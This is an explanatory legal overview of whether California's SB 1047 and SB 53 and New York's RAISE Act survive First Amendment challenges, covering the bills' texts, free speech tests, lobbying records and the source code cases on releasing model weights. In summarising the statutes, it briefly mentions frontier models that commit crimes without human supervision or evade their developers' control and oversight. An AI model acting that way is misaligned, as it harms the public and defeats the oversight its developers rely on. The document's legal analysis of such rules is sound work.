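# Legal scholarship on whether SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive the First Amendment

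## The three laws and the free speech tests applied to them

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the federal and state governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Between 2024 and 2026, the California and New York legislatures passed three bills on the safety of frontier models, which are AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The bills address catastrophic risks, such as weapons capable of mass killing and models that commit serious crimes without human supervision. Law professors, practicing lawyers, think tanks and trade groups have debated whether such bills restrict constitutionally protected speech or force companies to speak.

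Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). On September 29, 2025, he signed a scaled-down successor, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the bill on December 19, 2025, negotiated a rewrite with lawmakers, and signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

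The texts changed considerably, so an objection that a lawyer raised to SB 1047 in May 2024 may not apply to the August version. Likewise, an objection to the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act may not apply to the 2026 text.

### SB 1047 in spring and in August 2024

Under the text that the California Senate passed on May 21, 2024, a developer could either certify before training a model that it would lack certain dangerous abilities, or take a long list of precautions. To certify, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, as quoted in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an entry in a legislation tracker. A developer that could do so had a "limited duty exemption." Earlier drafts called much the same thing a "positive safety determination," and an April digest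 of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows the change of name.

The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one of that size. It defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable any of several harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other threats of comparable severity.

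*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a developer could vouch for a model that did not exist yet by comparing it with other models. The developer could argue that the new model would be weaker than a model that already had an exemption, or weaker than an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. In the April text, the developer submitted the resulting certificate, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

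A developer that could not certify had to secure the model against theft, build the means to shut it down and follow official guidance. It also had to write a safety framework, which SB 1047 called a "safety and security protocol," explaining how it assessed and reduced catastrophic risk. The framework went to the Division rather than to the public, and the Senate's text required regular audits of it, according to a second entry from Digital Policy Alert. The April text also barred such a developer from beginning training, and later from releasing the model widely, while an unreasonable risk remained that somebody would use a hazardous capability to cause critical harm.

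The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the bill's March draft, which would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a model and its weights deleted after harm occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

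LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between June 5 and August 22. The June amendments brought the bill closest to licensing. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), they abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model owed the full set of duties. They would also have required a developer, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. A certificate that a company must hold before release looks much like a license, although the committee insisted that the bill created no licensing regime.

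That requirement was gone by August. The enrolled text that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also had no Frontier Model Division. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training, the developer had to write and publish a safety framework, redacted where necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information. It also had to be able to shut the model down promptly. From 2026, an outside auditor had to check compliance every year, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement to the Attorney General assessing the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the framework would fail to prevent them. Developers had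 to report a safety incident within 72 hours.

The August bill required developers to publish far more than the spring version did. It also kept the restriction on release in section 22603(c), which barred developers from making a covered model available to the public, or using it for most purposes beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

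The August text limited the large fines to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state would calculate these fines from the cost of the computing power used in training. The list of remedies no longer included deleting a model, although the Attorney General could still seek an injunction. The August text also softened the framework's standard to "reasonable care." The April text had required "reasonable assurance" against hazardous capabilities or the harm they might do.

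Two parts of the August definition of critical harm bear directly on speech. For cyberattacks, it covered a model that carried out the attack or provided "precise instructions" for one. The part about instructions sounds like a rule about what a model writes. The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which kept most published knowledge outside the bill. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act contain a similar exclusion.

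### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to turn its recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor." The bill does not bar the release of models, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that it imposes no downstream liability on developers.

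California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework," that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it secures unreleased model weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model might get around oversight inside the company. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property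 damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The statute requires a developer to comply with its own published framework, but does not set how safe a model must be. Breaching the framework carries the same maximum penalty as failing to publish one. In the speech debate, a developer could argue that the law makes it write promises and then punishes it for breaking them, while the state could answer that the company chose what to promise.

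Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report must state plain facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Other reports go to the state instead of the public. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. A large developer must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, by default every three months. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the Assembly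 committee's analysis, an earlier draft would have made the internal-use assessments public.

One clause bars developers from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it, unless they made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, and an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030 was also dropped.

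### The two texts of the RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to the August version of SB 1047 than to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to write and publish a safety framework, keep detailed test records, put appropriate safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Section 1421(2) barred them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a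 first violation and $30 million for any later one.

The March 2026 text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repealed that bill's entire article and replaced it with a new one. The new article omits the bar on risky deployment. Its definitions, published framework, transparency report and ban on misleading statements follow SB 53, mostly word for word.

A few of the remaining differences between the New York and California laws could matter in court. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial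 Services consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the amount of required speech could grow without another vote of the legislature. SB 53 gives no agency an equivalent power.

New York kept one condition on operating. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not require a judgment on whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

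| Version | Who is covered | What they must do | What they must publish | What the text bars | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations or of similar performance | Certify that hazardous capabilities are reasonably excluded, or take precautions | Prices, if they sell access; the framework goes to the state | Without a certificate: training or wide release at unreasonable risk | 10%, then 30%, of development cost, excluding labor |
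| SB 1047, August 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, and of costly fine-tuned versions | Framework, shutdown ability, yearly audit, 72-hour incident reports | Redacted framework and audit report | Release or most use at unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost, after harm or imminent threat |
| SB 53, 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Follow own framework, 15-day incident reports, risk summaries to the state | Framework and transparency reports | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
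| RAISE, June 2025 | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Framework, safeguards, test records, 72-hour incident reports | Redacted framework | Deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm; knowing falsehoods in required documents | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE, March 2026 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but 72-hour reports; file a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | As SB 53 | False statements as in SB 53; operating without the filing | $1 million, then $3 million |

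### How a First Amendment case runs

A court hearing a free speech challenge must first decide whether the law regulates speech. Speech includes printed and spoken words and some conduct. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court treated burning a flag at a protest as expression because the protester meant to convey a message and onlookers were likely to understand it. Most conduct conveys no such message. When Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, the Court asked only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for the law (*Williamson v. Lee Optical*, 1955). The state nearly always wins under that standard, so a challenger's case depends heavily on showing that the law regulates speech.

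The Constitution also limits when the government can require a person or company to speak. The classic compelled speech case is *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the pledge. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act clearly involve speech because they require companies to write and publish text. It is harder to say whether the bars on release in SB 1047 and the first RAISE text do, because that depends on whether the thing held back, a file of model weights or a service that answers questions, is speech or carries somebody's speech.

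If speech is involved, the court asks whether the rule depends on content. The town of Gilbert, Arizona allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs that directed people to a church service. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court called this content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied. A single size limit for all signs would have been neutral. A law with neutral wording can still count as content-based if the government adopted it because it disliked a message. Courts also often treat a law that requires a statement as content-based, because the government has picked the subject.

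Both sides can find support in the bills' definitions. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon, which sounds like a category of information. The same definition also includes a model that evades its developer's control, which doesn't involve any particular category of information.

The court chooses which test to apply based on the answers so far. Content-based rules usually face strict scrutiny, the hardest test, under which the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Gilbert's sign rules failed because the town, which said it wanted tidy streets and safe traffic, could not explain why directional signs threatened either one more than political signs did. Laws occasionally survive strict scrutiny. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a ban on judicial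 candidates personally asking for campaign money.

A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important or substantial interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to. New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician, to keep the volume down. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court upheld the rule and said the city did not have to choose the least restrictive method.

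The O'Brien test is the form of intermediate scrutiny for laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him under a law against destroying such cards. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction because the draft system had a substantial need for the cards, that need was unrelated to suppressing O'Brien's message, and the law restricted expression no more than the need required. The case would have looked quite different if Congress had banned only the burning of cards in protest. Under O'Brien, a state would naturally argue that a limit on releasing a dangerous frontier AI model targets what the model can do, regardless of any ideas its release might express.

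Speech tied to a commercial transaction, called commercial speech, gets less protection than political or artistic speech. Courts review restrictions on it under the Central Hudson test, which comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a case about New York's ban on electric utilities advertising to promote the use of electricity. The test asks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, whether the state's interest is substantial, whether the restriction directly advances that interest, and whether it goes further than necessary. The Court found that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban advanced it, but struck down the ban because it also barred advertisements for devices that would save energy.

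Courts can review required commercial disclosures more leniently under the Zauderer test. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention those costs. Such a requirement is constitutional if the information is factual and uncontroversial, and if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. Nearly every part of this test is open to dispute when the disclosure is a company's own assessment of catastrophic risk, published outside any advertisement. In several disclosure cases, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has had to decide how far the test extends.

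Apart from these tests, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government rules or orders that block speech before it occurs instead of punishing it afterwards.

Whether the law survives scrutiny depends partly on the evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It rejected studies that showed only a correlation with aggression, because the state had to prove a direct causal link to harm. Courts are more willing to accept predictions under intermediate scrutiny. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Court accepted Congress's prediction that local television stations would suffer unless cable companies had to carry them.

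That gap is awkward for laws about disasters that have not happened. In SB 53's findings, the legislature expressed "concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks." A court applying intermediate scrutiny might well accept this prediction, given the scale of the harm, but under strict scrutiny it would seem weak without expert evidence. The legislature also found that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that the burden is light but also lets a challenger ask why the state needs to compel them. The legislature's answer was that not all developers report consistently or fully enough.

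### Facial and as-applied challenges

A company can challenge a law as applied or on its face. In an as-applied challenge, it argues that the law is unconstitutional in the company's circumstances, and if it wins, the law stays in place for other uses. In a facial challenge, it asks the court to strike down the law, or a provision of it, for everyone. For example, if a city requires parade permits and an official refuses a group's application because of its views, the group could bring an as-applied challenge. If the ordinance itself let officials charge whatever fee they liked, anyone subject to it could challenge it on its face. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a parade fee ordinance because it gave an administrator such discretion.

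Facial challenges are hard to win. In free speech cases, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back challenges to Florida and Texas laws on social media content moderation because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered, which they must do before making that comparison.

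SB 53's duties raise different First Amendment issues. A duty to list a model's supported languages is difficult to call controversial, while a duty to publish a summary of catastrophic risk is easier to challenge. A confidential report about an incident that has already injured someone raises other issues. Both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are severable, so a judge could strike down one duty and leave the rest in force. A challenger seeking quick relief would also ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law while the case proceeds. To get one, it must show, among other things, that it is likely to win.

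### Main writings

Some of the main scholarly writings are older than the statutes to which lawyers now apply them:

- 2023: Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. They lean toward protection for what AI models produce, largely because of the rights of the people who use them.
- April 2024: Alan Rozenshtein, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, in *Lawfare*, written while SB 1047 was still before the California Senate.
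- 2024: Peter Salib, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, in the *Washington University Law Review*, which takes the opposite side from Volokh, Lemley and Henderson.

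## Who raised free speech objections in the legislative record

Free speech hardly came up in the California committee debates on SB 1047 and SB 53. Opponents, mostly trade groups for technology companies and other businesses, argued about cost, innovation, liability and the need for federal standards. The explicit First Amendment objections appeared outside the hearings, in opinion articles and advocacy letters, and were usually brief.

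A company can bring a First Amendment case even if nobody raised the issue in the legislature, but a court may look to the legislative debates for evidence that the state considered less restrictive options. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept most people out of a zone around abortion clinic entrances, partly because the state had not shown that it seriously tried other methods.

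### SB 1047 in committee

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 38-page analysis of SB 1047, written for a hearing on April 2, 2024, does not discuss the First Amendment. Committee staff write these analyses before hearings to describe the bill and quote letters from both sides. This one lists nine business groups in opposition. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to vouch for a model's safety before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. Staff replied that a developer only had to work out whether it could vouch for the model, and that if it could not, it could still go ahead with the required precautions.

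The coalition also warned of a patchwork of inconsistent state laws and asked California to follow federal guidance. This was a policy argument rather than a claim of legal preemption, which requires federal law that overrides the state's. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, came closer to a speech argument. It complained that the bill "forces model developers to engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats." A lawyer could turn that into a compelled speech claim, since the state would be making a company write about dangers it does not believe in. But the group was arguing that the bill was unworkable, and staff answered with the fact that the heads of leading AI companies had signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

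No witness or legislator mentions free speech in the transcript of the Assembly privacy committee's June 18, 2024 hearing on SB 1047 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). An opposition witness from a San Diego weather forecasting company compared the bill to limiting the linear algebra taught in high school, and wanted the law to punish harmful uses instead. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber objected to regulatory uncertainty, the shutdown requirement and developers' liability for what other people do with their models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that often litigates free speech cases, registered its position as "support if amended" and gave no reasons.

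Cost got more attention than free speech. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, estimated that safety testing took a matter of weeks. He put the cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, or a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said that nobody had complained to her about the definition of critical harm. A challenger arguing that the bill regulated speech by its content would probably start with that definition. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, stressed that developers would not need the government's permission to build or release a model. That matters because a licensing requirement for speech is the classic prior restraint. However, the auditor's certificate in the June amendments undercut his point.

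Wiener made the point about permission to reassure members about innovation. He said that people in the AI field had urged him to add licensing, strict liability and a right for private parties to sue, and that he had refused. The state could cite this as evidence that he had considered alternatives, but all of them were stricter than the bill, and a court would be more interested in less restrictive ones.

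### Will Rinehart's claim

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, wrote in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (May 2024) that much of SB 1047 was "probably illegal under the First Amendment anyway."

Rinehart offered two kinds of support. The first was a quotation from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thought there was a "good (though untested) argument" that a company has a First Amendment right to train a large model on data it gathered without breaking copyright law or contracts. Rinehart had originally used the quotation in an article about proposals to pause AI development, and he wrote that the same analysis could extend to most of SB 1047.

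The second was a pair of cases from the 1990s disputes over encryption. In *Bernstein*, a mathematician challenged export controls on encryption software. The Ninth Circuit treated source code as speech but later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley*, a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming.

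These sources help answer whether the bill regulated speech at all, but Rinehart did not match the bill's duties to the speech they supposedly restricted, say whether a court would apply strict or intermediate scrutiny, or consider whether preventing mass casualties would justify the burden. Villasenor's argument best fits the spring text's ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. By August, the bill no longer contained that ban.

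Rinehart (2024) repeated the claim in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, published on September 9, after the bill had passed. He wrote that it "likely runs afoul of the First Amendment." His only argument was that requiring a kill switch "inherently involves the First Amendment," for which he cited his earlier work. A law can involve the First Amendment and still be valid, like the ban on destroying draft cards upheld in *O'Brien*. Rinehart did not explain what speech a company would lose by being able to shut its model down.

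Rinehart also made a more specific legal objection, unrelated to speech. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to collect identifying information from certain customers. In the May article, he cited the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston, who thought this appeared to violate the federal Stored Communications Act.

Rinehart's September article also suggests that the bill's supporters had thought little about speech. He had talked to about a dozen people, including active campaigners for the bill, and reported that only one knew of the First Amendment problems he saw in AI regulation. That person had learned about them from Rinehart's writing. This is anecdotal, and Rinehart opposed the bill, but it fits what happened in committee.

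### The industry's veto letter and the governor's veto

On August 30, 2024, two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They said they represented thousands of companies. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), they argued that the bill would hurt innovation, California's economy and national security, and that the federal AI Safety Institute should develop standards first, but they did not mention speech.

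The groups claimed that the bill would "effectively prohibit developers from releasing adaptable AI models." If models are speech, that comes close to alleging a prior restraint. But the groups based their claim on liability, arguing that developers could not foresee every misuse and that nobody had agreed on how to measure the risks.

Newsom's veto did not rest on free speech either, judging by the long passages of his message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the following year. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

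His point about smaller models has a counterpart in First Amendment law, where a law under strict scrutiny looks suspect if it leaves out things that cause the same harm, as Gilbert's sign rules did. CalChamber's coalition had made a similar criticism in April 2024, calling the definition of covered models both too broad and too narrow. A challenger could tie the point to speech, though neither the governor nor the coalition did.

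### SB 53

The first version of SB 53 contained little that opponents could object to on speech grounds. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered it in April 2025, the bill had only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The committee's analysis records no opposition.

In July, Wiener amended SB 53 to add the duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of that version reproduces long letters from opponents, but neither the letters nor the staff's comments discuss the First Amendment. The analyses of SB 53 and the Senate's analysis of SB 1047 also cite no opinion on speech from Legislative Counsel, the office that drafts bills and gives legislators legal advice. Legislators can keep such opinions private, so one may exist.

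Several of the complaints from July would fit easily into a First Amendment brief:

- Chamber of Progress attacked the bill's "forced transparency." It feared that transparency reports would reveal business strategy and security weaknesses, even with redactions, because a company had to describe and justify what it removed.
- The same group called the definition of catastrophic risk vague. Courts apply the constitutional rule against vague laws more strictly when a law restricts speech.
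- CalChamber's coalition objected to describing safety measures "in specific detail," and compared a published account of cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards. It also did not want developers to be stuck with a safety measure just because they had published it.
- The coalition wanted the ban on false or misleading statements to cover only intentional ones, or at least only intentional or reckless ones. First Amendment law often requires some fault of this kind before a state can punish a false statement.
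- It asked the state to accept the model cards that companies already published, with a short summary of testing. A challenger could offer this as a less restrictive alternative.

The enacted law partly adopted the coalition's position. It has looser wording on detail, an exception for reasonable, good-faith statements, and confidential filing of internal-use assessments. These changes would help California defend the law, even though industry had asked for changes on grounds of security and workability.

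Committee staff also made points that could help the state. They noted that model cards vary so much in detail that readers might get the false impression that some models are safer than others. Preventing deception is the interest the Supreme Court accepted in *Zauderer*. Staff also quoted what the governor's working group wrote about the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison supports disclosure in general but is weaker for risks that researchers still dispute.

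The bill's last committee hearing was on September 11, 2025. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Daylami thanked Wiener for his work, said CalChamber remained opposed unless he amended the bill further, and referred members to its letter. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress each agreed with CalChamber in a sentence. None of them raised free speech aloud, but they spoke too briefly for this to be strong evidence of what they thought. Anthropic, an AI developer that the bill would regulate, supported it.

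Legislators asked about innovation, criminals who would ignore the law, and companies outside California. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode, who supported the bill, said it would hold companies to safety promises they had already made in public. A state could cite his statement to argue that the burden is small, but the statement also confirms that the law attaches penalties to what companies say about safety. The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1.

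### The coalition letter against the RAISE Act

R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a letter that a coalition wrote to New York's legislative leaders on May 12, 2025, before the RAISE Act passed. The signatories included five trade groups (Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, SIIA, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association), the think tanks R Street and TechFreedom, and Engine, which lobbies for startups.

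The letter contains no speech argument. The coalition warned that the bill might require approval before a developer introduced or significantly updated a model. Such a requirement would be an obvious basis for a prior restraint argument, but the coalition objected that it would slow companies down and favor large ones over startups. The coalition also argued that the bill held developers responsible for other people's misuse, like blaming a carmaker for every accident, and that it would turn New York into a national regulator.

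A joint letter tends to contain only arguments that all the signatories accept and expect to persuade legislators, so the lack of a free speech objection in this one doesn't show that they saw no constitutional problem. NetChoice objected to compelled disclosure in its own letter on the RAISE Act a month later, and Chamber of Progress has argued elsewhere that conditions on release are prior restraints.

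### NetChoice's other veto requests and FIRE's statements

NetChoice regularly sues states over internet laws, and its members have included large technology companies such as Google and Meta. On September 29, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025) asked Newsom on NetChoice's behalf to veto five California bills. SB 53 was not among them, but Newsom signed it that same day, so the omission is weak evidence of whether NetChoice considered it constitutional.

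The letter shows that NetChoice cited the First Amendment when it wanted to make a speech argument. Lilly did so against four of the five bills. He argued that AB 56 would force social media platforms to give users unscientific warnings about lawful speech, and that AB 1064 would let the government decide what is true by requiring certain chatbots to "prioritize factual accuracy." Against the fifth bill, SB 7, he cited compliance costs of between $524 million and $1 billion a year. He mentioned SB 1047 only as a burdensome bill that would have hurt California's competitiveness.

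The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is a nonprofit that campaigns and litigates for free speech. In a statement at the start of the 2025 legislative sessions, FIRE argued that the First Amendment protects AI as it protects earlier tools for expression, and that laws against fraud, defamation and other wrongs already cover most of the harms that worry legislators. FIRE repeated this position a year later in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* and warned about broad AI bills that compel disclosures or interfere with "editorial judgment in AI design." Neither statement names SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

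The closest parallel is FIRE's 2025 objection to TRAIGA, a Texas bill that dealt largely with discrimination by AI systems. FIRE said the bill's requirement that developers publish regular risk reports would raise First Amendment concerns "when applied to an AI model's expressive output," and noted that a federal court had found a similar reporting duty for social media platforms likely unconstitutional. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require companies to publish risk assessments. But these assessments cover matters such as the theft of model weights and models that escape their developers' control, and FIRE's objection, as worded, may not apply to them.

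## Whether restricting the release of model weights restricts speech

SB 1047 would have made it hard to publish the weights of some frontier models. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Once it posts the weights online, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and share it, and the developer can't take it back. Law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) concluded in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that open release probably could not satisfy the precautions in the text that the California Senate passed in May 2024. In practice, a developer could publish weights under that text only if it could certify that the model lacked hazardous capabilities.

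The August version of SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act also banned some releases. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act do not, so the dispute would matter again only if a legislature revived such a ban.

The free speech objection to limits on weights first arose over federal policy. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments on models with widely available weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital rights group, told the agency that the government might have to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. A joint letter led by CDT and Mozilla warned that courts might apply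 the First Amendment to export controls on weights, citing a line of cases that treat source code as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024) replied to the joint letter that April in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He was writing about possible export controls and did not mention SB 1047, but his argument became the basis for the later defense of the bill.

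### What the source code cases decided

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed an export license. He had described his method in a paper, a set of English instructions, and source code, which is the text programmers write in a language such as C. A computer can't run source code until another program converts it into object code, a string of ones and zeros.

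In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Relying on expert statements, the majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was concerned only with what the code could do, but the majority answered that some ability to control a computer does not remove the protection that expression otherwise has. The majority struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint.

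Snuffle was an unusually good example for Bernstein's side. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out a component it needed to encrypt anything. Bernstein had written it partly to make the political point that the rules controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, a common type of program that he could easily turn into an encryption program. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is surely not expressive. In a footnote, it declined to address object code, which resembles weights much more than source code does.

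Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use encryption code to discuss ideas, but thought most people who receive it just want to keep their messages private. He considered exporting the code more like supplying a tool than speaking, and thought Bernstein should have brought an as-applied challenge.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the majority opinion on September 30, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). That rehearing never took place. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), the government changed the rules again, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back in April 2000, and the trial judge held in 2003 that Bernstein had no standing to challenge the new rules. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled, which doesn't match this history,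 but he is right that the opinion has no legal force. Judges can borrow its reasoning, and several have, but even federal courts in California do not have to follow it.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in that circuit. The export rules allowed Peter Junger to export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but required a license for the electronic version. The trial judge had reasoned that source code got no First Amendment protection because its function overshadowed its expressive side. The appeals court disagreed, holding that source code is protected and that judges should consider its function when they decide how far the government may regulate it. The court discussed intermediate scrutiny but never applied it, because the government had just amended the rules.

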